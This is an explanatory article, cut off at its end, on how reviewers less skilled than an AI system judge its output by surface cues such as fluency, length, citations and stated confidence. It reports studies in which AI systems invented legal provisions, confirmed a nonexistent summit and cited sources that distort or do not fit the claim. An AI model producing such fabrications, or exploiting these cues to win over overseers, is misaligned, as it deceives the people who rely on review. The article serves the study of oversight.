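# Plausibility checks by reviewers who lack the expertise to verify an output

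## What a plausibility check is and when a reviewer is outclassed

A plausibility check is a judgement of whether a piece of work could be right, based on how it looks and how well it fits with what the reviewer already knows. It does not establish that the work is right. For example, an editor doubts a statistic because it would give a town more residents than its country. A manager who cannot program sends back a sales report because it shows a negative number of customers. Neither could have produced the work, and neither knows the right figure.

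Verification establishes whether an output is correct, for example by working through every step of a proof. It usually takes longer than a plausibility check and often requires knowledge the reviewer doesn't have, which is ordinarily why reviewers settle for plausibility.

AI systems now write code, mathematical proofs and scientific text for people who could not have written them. An outclassed reviewer is one who is less skilled at a task than the system whose output they are reviewing. The label applies to one task at a time. A cardiologist may be an outclassed reviewer of a system's code but an adequate reviewer of its advice on heart disease. The label also depends on the system, so a reviewer whose skill hasn't changed can become outclassed when the system improves. An outclassed reviewer can still detect some errors, but not all.

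### One multiplication

A person might calculate 17 × 24 by adding 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 to get 408. They could verify the answer by adding ten 24s (240) and seven 24s (168), which also gives 408, or by dividing 408 by 24 to get 17.

A plausibility check needs neither calculation. Since 17 lies between 15 and 20, the product must lie between 15 × 24 = 360 and 20 × 24 = 480. Its last digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and 7 × 4 = 28, so the product ends in 8.

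If a system returns 4,080, the answer fails the size estimate. An answer of 407 passes the size estimate but fails the last-digit test. An answer of 418 passes both tests but is wrong. Twelve whole numbers between 360 and 480 end in 8, and a reviewer who has only these two tests has no reason to prefer the correct one, 408, to the other eleven.

A reviewer who knows a little more arithmetic can do better, still without multiplying. Because 24 is a multiple of 3, the product must be too, and so must the sum of the product's digits. The digits of 418 add up to 13, so 418 is wrong. Only 378, 408, 438 and 468 remain. The product must also be a multiple of 8, because 24 is, and 408 is the only one of the four that qualifies. The reviewer has now excluded every alternative, which amounts to verifying the answer.

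So several plausibility tests can together verify an answer if they rule out every other candidate. Which candidates a reviewer can rule out depends on which tests they know, which is one way expertise matters. Multiplication is unusually easy to check like this, though, because the candidates are whole numbers in a short range and each test removes a known share of them. Nobody can list the possible versions of a forty-page proof and rule them out one by one, and a reviewer who has run a few tests on such a proof does not know how many wrong versions would have passed.

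### Misses and false alarms

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A miss is accepting a wrong output, and a false alarm is rejecting or flagging a correct one.

| | Output is correct | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts it** | Right decision | Miss |
| **Reviewer flags it** | False alarm | Right decision |

Accepting 418 as the product of 17 and 24 is a miss. A reviewer would raise a false alarm if they rounded 17 down to 10 and 24 down to 20, expected something near 200, and flagged the correct answer, 408, as far too large. Checking against the bounds of 360 and 480 can never cause a false alarm, because the true product has to lie between them. But most plausibility checks on real work rely at least partly on a vague sense of what the answer should be, which can cause false alarms.

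In software testing, an "oracle" is whatever testers use to decide whether a program has passed a test. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Kaner describes the miss and the false alarm as the two classic mistakes a tester can make by relying on one. He therefore softens the usual definition, describing an oracle as a tool that helps the tester decide but sometimes points to the wrong decision. The same description fits a plausibility check.

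A fallible check can still lower the error rate. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong, and a reviewer flags 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. The reviewer then accepts 80 wrong outputs and 720 correct ones, so the error rate falls from 20% of all outputs to 10% of the accepted ones.

A reviewer who flags 30% of outputs regardless of merit rejects 300 and accepts 140 wrong ones and 560 correct ones. Errors still make up 20% of the accepted work, the same share as before review. A reviewer who trusts confident prose and distrusts honest qualifications can do worse. If this reviewer flags 20% of the wrong outputs and 40% of the correct ones, the accepted work contains 160 wrong outputs and 480 correct ones. The error rate rises to 25%, so the user would have been better off with no review.

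The general condition is short. Let *w* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags. Among the outputs that the reviewer accepts, the share that is wrong equals

w(1 − d) / [w(1 − d) + (1 − w)(1 − f)]

and this is smaller than *w* exactly when *d* is larger than *f*. A check is useful, in other words, only if it flags wrong outputs more often than correct ones. Counting the errors that a reviewer caught is not enough to establish that, because a reviewer who flags everything catches every error. One also has to know how often the reviewer flagged work that was fine.

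The condition is a minimum, and meeting it does not make a check worth the effort. Suppose the same reviewer, who flags 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones, checks a better system that gets only 20 outputs in 1,000 wrong. The reviewer now flags 12 wrong outputs and 98 correct ones, so nearly nine flags in ten are false alarms. Someone has to look into all 110 flags, and if nobody available can verify the outputs, it is hard to see how anyone would tell the 12 from the 98.

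*d* depends on the system's errors as well as on the reviewer. If the system's only fault is to add a stray zero, the reviewer with the size estimate and the last-digit test catches every error, but the same reviewer catches none if the system only ever carries one ten too many or too few, giving 418 or 398. Any figure for how many errors people catch therefore applies to the people and errors studied, and it may not carry over to a stronger system, whose errors may be less visible.

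### Programs whose right output nobody knows

An early and exact statement of the problem comes from software testing. The standard way to test a program is to run it on some input and compare the output with the correct one. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) covers cases where the tester doesn't have the correct output. Weyuker calls a program non-testable if no oracle (a means of checking the output) exists for it, or if working out the correct output would take the tester an extraordinary amount of effort. Such programs are common because people write many programs to find answers they don't know. For example, someone who forecasts tomorrow's temperatures with a weather model can't yet compare the forecast with the actual temperatures.

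Weyuker observes, in a passage quoted by the software-testing site DevelopSense, that a tester can frequently "state with assurance that a result is incorrect" without knowing the correct result. The site gives the example of the cosine function, whose values always lie between −1 and 1. If a program returns 4.2 for the cosine of 72, the tester can reject the output without knowing the correct value.

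The range test can show that a cosine is wrong, but passing it proves very little. The cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, and the cosine of 72 radians is about −0.97. A program that confuses the two units will return one where the user wanted the other, and the test will miss the error because both numbers lie between −1 and 1. DevelopSense says of tests in general that a pass cannot prove correctness when the oracle is fallible.

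The main contribution of Weyuker's account to the study of outclassed reviewers is the point that rejecting an absurd result can take much less knowledge than confirming a correct one. A person can therefore be well equipped to reject absurd results without being able to confirm correct ones. Later researchers have built on this difference by developing tests that need no known answer.

Her tester is better placed than many reviewers of AI output, however. A programmer who tests a cosine routine knows what a cosine is and what range it must have, and lacks only the number the routine should return. An outclassed reviewer of a proof in algebraic geometry may lack the concepts needed to recognize an absurd result, and can then confidently reject fewer results.

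### Measuring a skill gap

Saying that a reviewer is outclassed requires measuring the reviewer and whoever or whatever produced the output on the same task. The best-known attempt to measure the human side is GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), which David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the design. GPQA consists of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in each field wrote the questions so that a web search would not reveal the answer. Experts who held or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field then tried the questions, as did highly skilled people from outside it.

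The experts answered 65% of the questions correctly. The non-experts were capable and motivated, had unrestricted access to the web, and spent an average of more than 30 minutes per question. They answered 34% correctly, nine percentage points above the 25% expected from blind guessing.

The human scores date from a time when GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 39%. Current models are near the ceiling. Their published scores are mostly for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 harder questions. LLM Reference's *GPQA*, a table that collects results from several evaluators, lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 96.4% on Diamond, from a run that the research institute Epoch AI started on 13 October 2026. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*GPQA Diamond Benchmark*), a difference of less than one question.

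Newer models may have done slightly better, but evaluators are losing interest in the test. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* marks it as saturated, and the company no longer runs it on new releases. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it as a legacy evaluation. LLM Reference's top 25 scores include none for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places that model five points above GPT-6 Astra on the firm's general index.

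The 96.4% score is not directly comparable with the human scores of 65% and 34%. Artificial Analysis prints the human scores next to the Diamond subset, but *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports them for the full set of 448 questions. A question entered Diamond only if both of the experts who tried it answered correctly and most of the non-experts answered incorrectly. Because this rule fixed the experts' record in advance, a Diamond score cannot show whether a model has overtaken them. The comparison with non-experts is much safer. On each Diamond question, most of them answered incorrectly, so their average on the subset has to be below 50%, while the best models score above 96%. On questions of this kind, a skilled reviewer from outside the field is outclassed by a wide margin.

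A non-expert's score of 34% on GPQA doesn't determine how many wrong answers they would accept as a reviewer. GPQA tests how well people answer questions, while a reviewer decides whether one proposed answer is acceptable. Two imaginary non-experts could both score 34% and still differ in how well they judge proposed answers.

On GPQA, Anna knows the answer to 12% of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest, which gives her 12% plus a quarter of 88%, or 34%. Ben never knows an answer, but on every question he can see that one of the three wrong options is absurd. He guesses among the other three options, which gives him about 33%, a score practically indistinguishable from Anna's.

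Now suppose both of them review a system's answers instead, and flag only those they can tell are wrong. If each wrong answer is a random pick from the three wrong options, Anna flags 12% of the wrong answers, since she recognises an error only where she knows the truth. Ben flags a third of them, nearly three times as many, and neither flags a correct answer. But if the system is good enough to avoid the absurd option that Ben can rule out, and errs only by choosing one of the other two, Ben flags nothing, while Anna still catches 12% of the errors.

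## What reviewers go by when they cannot check the content

Anna and Ben each knew something about their questions, even if it was only which option was absurd. A reviewer who knows less than that can still look at how well a piece of work reads, how long it is, how many sources it cites, how sure its author sounds, and who produced it. Cues like these make up much of an output's surface plausibility, which is how correct it appears to a given reviewer, whether or not it is correct.

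A cue helps only if it is more common in correct work than in wrong work. Suppose that 20% of the reports reaching a manager are wrong, and that 80% of the correct reports are well written but only 30% of the wrong ones are. If the manager accepts only well-written reports, about 9% of the accepted reports will be wrong. Now suppose every author starts using a tool that makes 95% of reports well written, whether they are right or wrong. Under the same rule, 20% of the accepted reports will be wrong, even if the manager judges prose as well as before, because good prose is now equally common in correct and wrong reports.

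### What polish used to cost

Good writing takes time, but usually less for someone who knows the subject. Economists call this a costly signal, an idea from Michael Spence's 1973 work. Anyone could send the signal, but only able people find it worth the effort, so employers and other readers can learn something about the writer's ability from it.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured such a signal on Freelancer.com, where freelancers apply for coding jobs with a short written proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal addressed the job, and click data to measure how long the applicant had spent on the proposal. Before AI writing tools spread, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as asking for $26 less, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to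 value tailoring because it reflected effort, which predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

Once AI tools were widely used, the scores no longer predicted completion. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, applicants tended to have spent less effort on the higher-scoring ones. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without the signal, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

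In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied how the launch of that tool in April 2023 affected the same platform. Using it raised the match between a cover letter and the job post by 1.31 standard deviations, and the applicants who had previously written the least tailored letters gained the most. After the launch, the correlation between this match and employer callbacks fell by 52%. Employers could not see who had used the tool, and the correlation also fell for letters written without it, so applicants who still tailored their own letters got less credit for doing so.

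### Fluency and formality

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for the ease with which a person takes in information. Readers tend to take that ease as a sign that a statement is true. This habit is reasonable with human authors, since people who understand a subject can usually explain it clearly. It fails with a system that writes just as clearly about things it has got wrong. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, calls the resulting error "epistemia" in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. He argues that readers accept linguistic plausibility in place of truth because they have learned to trust fluency.

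Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how laypeople judge medical answers. They took 150 questions that doctors had answered on an online health platform and generated a second set of answers with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Four physicians rated the AI answers, which the researchers sorted into high accuracy (56%) and low accuracy (44%). In the main experiment, 96 laypeople each read ten questions, each with one answer, without knowing who or what had written it. The participants judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers.

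The laypeople flagged 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones. If they had reviewed the original set at those rates, about 42% of the answers they accepted would have been low-accuracy, compared with 44% of the whole set. In a separate test, they did no better than chance at telling AI answers from doctors' answers. They also found the AI answers, accurate or not, easier to understand than the doctors' answers, although the two did not differ significantly in length or on a standard readability formula. This fits the fluency explanation but cannot confirm it, because the experiment did not vary fluency by itself.

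Formal text is often harder to read, but readers respect it because people usually take years to learn the conventions of a court judgment or a scientific paper, and they learn the content as they do. A language model can reproduce the conventions without having mastered the content.

The National Appeal Chamber in Poland, which rules on disputes over public contracts, has an entrance exam in which candidates draft a judgment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the exam to three language models under the candidates' time limits, and the official jury marked the results. The jury could award up to 90 points for substance and 10 for language, and the pass mark was 50. GPT-4.1 earned 7 points for language but only 30 for substance, and Claude 4 Sonnet earned 7 and 23. Neither they nor Bielik, a smaller Polish model, earned any points for their use of legal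 provisions, and some provisions they cited did not exist.

Even so, Karp and colleagues report that the jury at first shared the impression that the judgments were legally valid. They don't say how many jurors had this impression or how long it lasted. The models tested are well behind current ones, so their marks are a poor guide to how an AI system would do in the exam today. The jury's experience is still relevant, though. Its members were experts and found the errors by reading closely, but a client or junior official who can't read the judgment that closely has only the first impression to go by.

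Scientific papers show the same weakening over a much larger sample. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. They estimated which authors had used a language model from word patterns in the abstracts, and measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of AI help, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

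However, publication is an imperfect measure of quality. Reviewers who recognise and dislike AI prose might mark it down, which could explain some of the reversal even if the research were equally good. Either way, an editor could no longer count elaborate prose in a paper's favour. Such prose is also becoming more common. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, studied 21.36 million abstracts and found that vocabulary became sharply more complex in 2024 in every tier of journal, while sentence structure became simpler.

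### Length

The length of an answer can indicate how much its author knows, because people who know more about a subject can say more about it, and a longer answer gives its author more chances to be caught in a mistake. Length stops being informative when extra paragraphs take no effort to write and the reader can't check what they say.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people questions with a language model's answers and explanations. The participants, most of whom lacked specialist knowledge, estimated how likely each answer was to be right. One experiment varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence.

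People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. But longer explanations raised confidence in correct and wrong answers alike, so people got no better at telling them apart. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Someone who is guessing would score 50%. The average was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a gap too small to be evidence of a real difference. A reviewer who responds this way raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors.

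People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. This may also affect reviewers, because a reviewer who understands every sentence of a long explanation can easily feel that they have followed the argument, and nobody tests this by asking them to reproduce it.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that people outside the laboratory tended to prefer longer answers. They collected 12,652 votes from people who put a question to two anonymous AI systems, most of which could search the web, and chose between the answers. This preference was less than half as strong on simple factual questions. The votes are weaker evidence of misplaced trust than the confidence ratings that Steyvers and colleagues collected, because they record only which answer people liked, and a longer answer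 may have been more useful.

In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators scored answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat in three rounds of ten, seven and six questions. They tended to reward length and number of references, and one complained that an answer was "too brief" although it was clear and complete. They also confused the scoring criteria, for instance by treating correctness as a matter of depth. On a question about travelling to a meeting by train, their marks for relevance ranged from the lowest to the highest.

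The evaluators came from the researchers' own team, and three people are too few to estimate any rate. The study is still useful because the evaluators were academics who knew they were looking for faults. They could have looked up the answers to many of the questions, which concerned news events or everyday matters such as refunds for a delayed bus. Evidently, reviewers can rely on appearance when checking is merely tedious, not only when the subject is beyond them.

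### Citations

A citation lets readers check the source, which is risky for an author who hasn't read it or has misreported it. Honest and careful authors face less risk, so they can cite more. This reasoning depends on some readers checking the citations.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran a randomised experiment in which 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some one and some five. For part of the group, the researchers replaced the relevant links with links taken at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more, and five citations raised it no more than one did.

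Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that came with citations, or just under 10%. Checking meant only hovering over a citation to see the web address. Participants reported less trust in the answers they checked, but the experiment can't show whether checking lowered their trust or they checked because they already had doubts.

Users of Search Arena did favour answers with more citations. The results may differ because Miroyan and colleagues showed two answers side by side, which makes citation counts easy to compare, while each participant in the trust experiment saw only one number of citations throughout. In about 800 of the conversations, Miroyan and colleagues also used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims. Supporting citations improved an answer's chances of being preferred (a coefficient of 0.285 in their statistical model), but irrelevant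 ones helped almost as much (0.273).

A language model can easily attach a citation to a claim, sometimes to a work that does not exist. Citations to real sources can also mislead. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports that, of the citations it examined from AI systems with web search, 30.6% distorted their sources and 27.1% pointed to sources unsuited to the subject. When an answer faithfully repeats an unsuitable source, the reader sees no reason to suspect it. Opening the link would even seem to confirm the claim, since the page contains it.

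### Expressed confidence

People who know an answer are usually surer of it than people who are guessing, and others stop listening to those who are often confidently wrong. Among people who know each other, a confident tone is therefore some evidence that an answer is right. It is much weaker evidence when the tone does not depend on how likely the answer is to be right.

Steyvers and colleagues instructed models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the same answer. People's confidence in the answer fell with each step down in stated certainty, for every model and both types of question tested. Participants understood the wording, but it came from the instructions and was unrelated to the model's chance of being right.

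The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers give some information about the chance that its answer is correct. When the researchers read these probabilities, they found that they ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did so only 59% to 60% of the time. Quattrociocchi writes that a model can distinguish reliable claims from unreliable ones only by analogy with patterns in language. If so, those patterns were a better guide on these questions than the explanations were for readers.

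Developers could therefore make expressed confidence a somewhat more reliable cue. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions were no more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not supply a better one. Training that rewards convincing answers works against this improvement, since it can make a confident tone more common whether or not the confidence is justified.

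### Familiarity and prior belief

Repetition makes a statement seem truer. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and they usually explain it by the fact that familiar statements take less effort to process. Familiarity is some guide to truth, because people repeat accurate statements for good reasons and most individual mistakes never spread, though popular misconceptions are an exception. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so even their wrong answers often use familiar phrases and arguments.

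Reviewers come closer to judging the content when they check whether it fits what they already believe. Quattrociocchi writes in Scientific American that people faced with a doubtful headline compare it with what they know, consider the source's record, and ask whether the event could realistically have happened given how such things usually go. This plausibility check can work very well, as it did for the editor who doubted that a town could have more residents than its country. But the check is only as good as the beliefs behind it, and reviewers who lack expertise often have few beliefs that bear on the point.

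Even a well-informed reader can find nothing to object to in a false answer. Oliveira and colleagues asked the chatbots about an AI & Democracy Summit in Brussels in April 2025, which never took place. Gemini confirmed it and listed outcomes such as stronger AI governance, with credible sources on those topics. Knowing European politics would have made the answer more believable, because Brussels hosts many conferences on such topics. To catch the error, a reader would have needed a list of the conferences that took place.

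In another case the researchers asked Gemini what had changed in a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway. None of the three evaluators reported the contradiction, although noticing it required no knowledge of UNESCO.

### Reputation of the source

Reputation is harder to fake than good prose because it depends on past work. Employers on Freelancer.com seem to have relied on it more as tailored cover letters lost their value. Cui and colleagues report that the correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%. This shift favours established workers over newcomers, however good the newcomers are. Kusumegi and colleagues expect something similar in science, with editors paying more attention to authors' institutions as writing quality becomes less informative.

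Shekar and colleagues told a further group of laypeople that medical answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of their real source. The labels generally made little difference. One exception was that people trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when they believed a doctor had given them. The doctor label did not increase trust in low-accuracy answers, so laypeople were not simply deferring to it.

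Reputation cannot help a reviewer tell a single AI system's right answers from its wrong ones, because they all share the same track record. A record of 95% correct answers is a good reason to use the system, but a reviewer who accepts every answer leaves the error rate at 5%. To lower it, the reviewer needs a cue that differs from one answer to the next. The error rate may also be higher than 5% if the new questions are harder than those in the record.

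### Correct work that looks wrong

Each of these cues can also lead reviewers to mark down correct work, since a correct answer may be short, cite nothing, or begin by admitting doubt. Studies of overtrust seldom look for this error.

Shekar and colleagues found signs of the problem among physicians. Six who did not know where the medical answers came from rated the AI answers and the doctors' answers about equally. Three others, who did know, rated the AI answers significantly lower for accuracy, strength and completeness. Some of the gap may be due to the three being stricter raters, and nobody established which group was closer to the truth.

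These three physicians were among the four whose ratings sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy for the main experiments. If they rated the AI answers too harshly, some answers in the low-accuracy group were more accurate than their ratings, and the laypeople who accepted them made fewer mistakes than it seems.

Unfamiliarity is an especially unreliable sign of error when the system is more skilled than the reviewer. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Conventional teaching advised against this because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the side. The move baffled expert commentators, and some at first suspected a mistake. Lee took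 more than ten minutes to reply.

AlphaGo won, and professionals who studied the game came to regard move 37 as one of its best moves. The commentators were right that the move was strange. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human player would choose it at about 1 in 10,000. But the commentators were wrong to infer that the move was bad because no expert would play it. That inference had been reliable while experts were the strongest players, because a move they all avoided was usually bad.

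Trusting every strange move would not have worked either. Lee won the fourth game, three days later, after finding an unexpected move of his own. AlphaGo answered it with several moves that again puzzled the commentators, and this time the moves were bad. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that AlphaGo had made a mistake at move 79 and had not detected it until about move 87.

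## Whether judging work takes the skill of producing it

The Go commentators misjudged AlphaGo's moves because AlphaGo was a stronger player than they were. A sceptic could generalise from their experience:

1. Telling right answers from wrong ones in a field takes knowledge of that field.
2. An outclassed reviewer lacks that knowledge.
3. So an outclassed reviewer's verdicts carry no information about whether the work is correct.

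If the conclusion is true, the reviewer flags wrong and correct outputs at the same rate (*d* = *f* in the earlier formula), so review leaves the error rate unchanged.

The argument works only if "knowledge of that field" means the same thing in both premises. If it means the skill to produce the work, many reviewers do lack it, but the first premise looks false, since people who can't cook can tell when food is burnt. If it means any knowledge that bears on the answer, the first premise is hard to deny, but the second is false because almost every reviewer has some. For example, a reviewer who knows only that 17 × 24 must end in 8 can reject 407 as the answer. The sceptic needs a meaning that makes both premises true, and whether there is one depends on the task.

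### Plato's physician

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates argues for something close to the first premise. Another speaker, Critias, has proposed that temperance is a knowledge of knowledge, which would let a person tell who knows things and who doesn't. Socrates asks whether someone with only this general ability could tell a real physician from a quack.

Plato has Socrates argue that people who do not know medicine could not test a physician. They might notice that the physician has knowledge of some kind, but Socrates points out that sciences differ by their subject matter, and the subject matter of medicine is health and disease. To test the physician, they would have to judge what he says and does about health and disease, which requires knowing medicine. Socrates concludes that an expert can recognise only a fellow expert in the same art.

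Socrates is attacking Critias's definition, and the dialogue ends without an agreed one, so the argument may not be Plato's settled view. It works well against a person who has only a general ability to recognise knowledge. Real patients have more evidence, because they know whether they got better. One outcome tells them little, since many illnesses pass without treatment and good physicians lose patients too. Over several hundred similar patients, though, a quack's results would probably be worse than a physician's, and someone who knew no medicine could notice this by counting recoveries.

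### Whether unskilled people can see errors

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued that the skills needed to do a task well are often the ones needed to judge how well somebody did it. They tested students on humour, logic and grammar and asked them to estimate how they ranked against the others. Students in the bottom quarter ranked at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd.

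That gap is less informative than it looks, because results much like Kruger and Dunning's would appear even if weak and strong students were equally ignorant of their own standing. Suppose nobody has any idea how they did, and everyone guesses the 60th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose average rank is about the 12th percentile, would overestimate themselves by about 48 points. The top quarter, whose average rank is about the 87th percentile, would underestimate themselves by about 27. Luck on the test widens the gap further, because some students in the bottom quarter had a bad day, and their estimates may reflect how they usually do.

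Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tried to avoid these problems in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (2020). They compared the intelligence scores of 929 people with their self-ratings, using methods that don't depend on sorting people into quarters, and found little sign that less able people judged themselves less accurately. Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths disagreed in 2021. They tested several thousand people on grammar and logic, and their data best fitted a model in which weaker performers are worse at telling whether they answered a question correctly. The effect may well be real, but the famous 50-point gap doesn't measure it.

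Kruger and Dunning also tested how well people judge others' work, as reviewers do. They invited students who had scored in the top and bottom quarters on the grammar test back to grade five other students' tests. The top group's grades had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom group. The objection about percentiles doesn't apply here, because the result doesn't depend on students' estimates of their own rank.

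The figures are rough because only 36 students took part. They support a weaker version of the first premise, that less skilled people are worse judges. They also count against the sceptic's conclusion, because uninformative verdicts would have a correlation of zero. But the bottom group had an easier job than a reviewer outclassed by a system that no longer makes ordinary mistakes, because they were grading other students' tests, which presumably contained many such mistakes.

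### Goldman's novice

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice who can't judge the content at all could choose between two experts who disagree. He identifies five kinds of indirect evidence the novice could use: how each expert argues against the other, how many other experts agree with each, what qualifications they have, whether they have interests or biases that might affect their opinions, and how often they have been right before.

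Goldman argues that a novice can learn which of an expert's past answers were right, because a statement the novice can't assess at one time may be easy to check later. Someone who knows no astronomy can't assess a prediction that there will be an eclipse in a given town on a given day in the next century, but anyone in the town on that day can see whether it happens. A novice who has seen many such predictions come true has good evidence that the astronomer knows the subject. This answers Socrates in fields where outsiders can eventually see the results.

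Agreement among experts is harder to use. Goldman argues that if an expert has a thousand followers who repeat whatever he says, their agreement adds nothing, because they would have agreed just as readily if he were wrong. A second opinion counts only if the person giving it is more likely to agree with the first expert when that expert is right. David Coady objected in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that opinions don't have to be independent to add evidence. For example, a follower may have had good reasons for choosing whom to follow, and then the choice itself is some evidence.

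C. Thi Nguyen raised a more serious problem in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*. He argued that some fields, perhaps including ethics, have no equivalent of a predicted eclipse, which non-experts can check for themselves. People in such a field need good judgement to pick good advisers, so those who start with poor judgement pick poor advisers, and their judgement may get worse as a result.

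Goldman's evidence is also more useful for choosing an expert than for checking an answer. Like reputation, an expert's qualifications and interests stay the same from one answer to the next. Arguments and agreement do vary, but Goldman's novice judges an argument partly by how quickly and smoothly the expert replies to objections, and a fluent system can reply that way even when it is wrong.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

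The first premise is weakest where a simple test can show whether an answer is right. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. Finding them is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

Most people can't tell at a glance whether 8,051 is prime, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that it isn't if they are told that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The two factors are a certificate, which is extra information supplied with an answer to make it easy to check.

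A claim that a number is prime is harder to support than a claim that it is composite. The number 8,053 is prime, but no single multiplication shows this. The obvious way to check is to divide it by each of the 24 primes up to 89 and find that none goes in exactly. Mathematicians have short certificates that prove a number is prime, but these are useful only to a reviewer who knows enough number theory to see why they work.

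For some tasks a reviewer can do without a certificate. In 1977, the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for products of matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]],

where each inner bracket is a row, and suppose a system claims that their product is

C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]].

The reviewer picks a random vector *r* (here a pair of numbers, each 0 or 1). They multiply B by *r*, multiply A by the result, and compare the answer with C times *r*. If C is the product AB, the two must be equal.

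With *r* = (0, 1), B times *r* is (6, 8), and A times (6, 8) is (1 × 6 + 2 × 8, 3 × 6 + 4 × 8) = (22, 50). C times *r* is (22, 51), so C is wrong. With *r* = (1, 0), B times *r* is (5, 7), and A times (5, 7) and C times *r* are both (19, 43). This check misses the error because it uses only the first column of C, and the error is in the second.

Only two of the four possible vectors, (0, 1) and (1, 1), expose the error, so a single trial catches it half the time. One trial catches a wrong product at least half the time for matrices of any size. To see why, suppose that C has an error in column *j* of some row, and that the reviewer chooses the *j*th entry of *r* last. Changing this entry from 0 to 1 changes C times *r* and the true product times *r* by different amounts in that row, so they can be equal for at most one of the two choices.

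If the reviewer draws a new random vector each time, a wrong product passes all *k* trials with probability at most 1/2ᵏ, which is less than one in a thousand for 10 trials and less than one in a million for 20. A correct product always passes. If 20% of a system's products are wrong and the reviewer runs 10 trials on each, at most about one in 4,000 of the accepted products will be wrong.

The bound also doesn't depend on the size of the error. The claimed product above contains a near-miss error, one that leaves the output close to correct, and a reviewer going by appearance would have little reason to suspect the 51. Freivalds' test is just as likely to catch 51 as 5,100. A system also can't tailor a wrong answer to pass the test, as long as the reviewer draws the vectors after receiving the answer.

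But Freivalds' test reduces the work a reviewer has to do without reducing the knowledge they need. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, while 20 trials of the test take about 60 million. A reviewer who can multiply a matrix by a vector already knows enough to multiply two matrices, which is the same operation repeated for each column. The reviewer is slower than the system, but doesn't lack expertise the way a layperson reading a proof does.

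### The Jacobian conjecture

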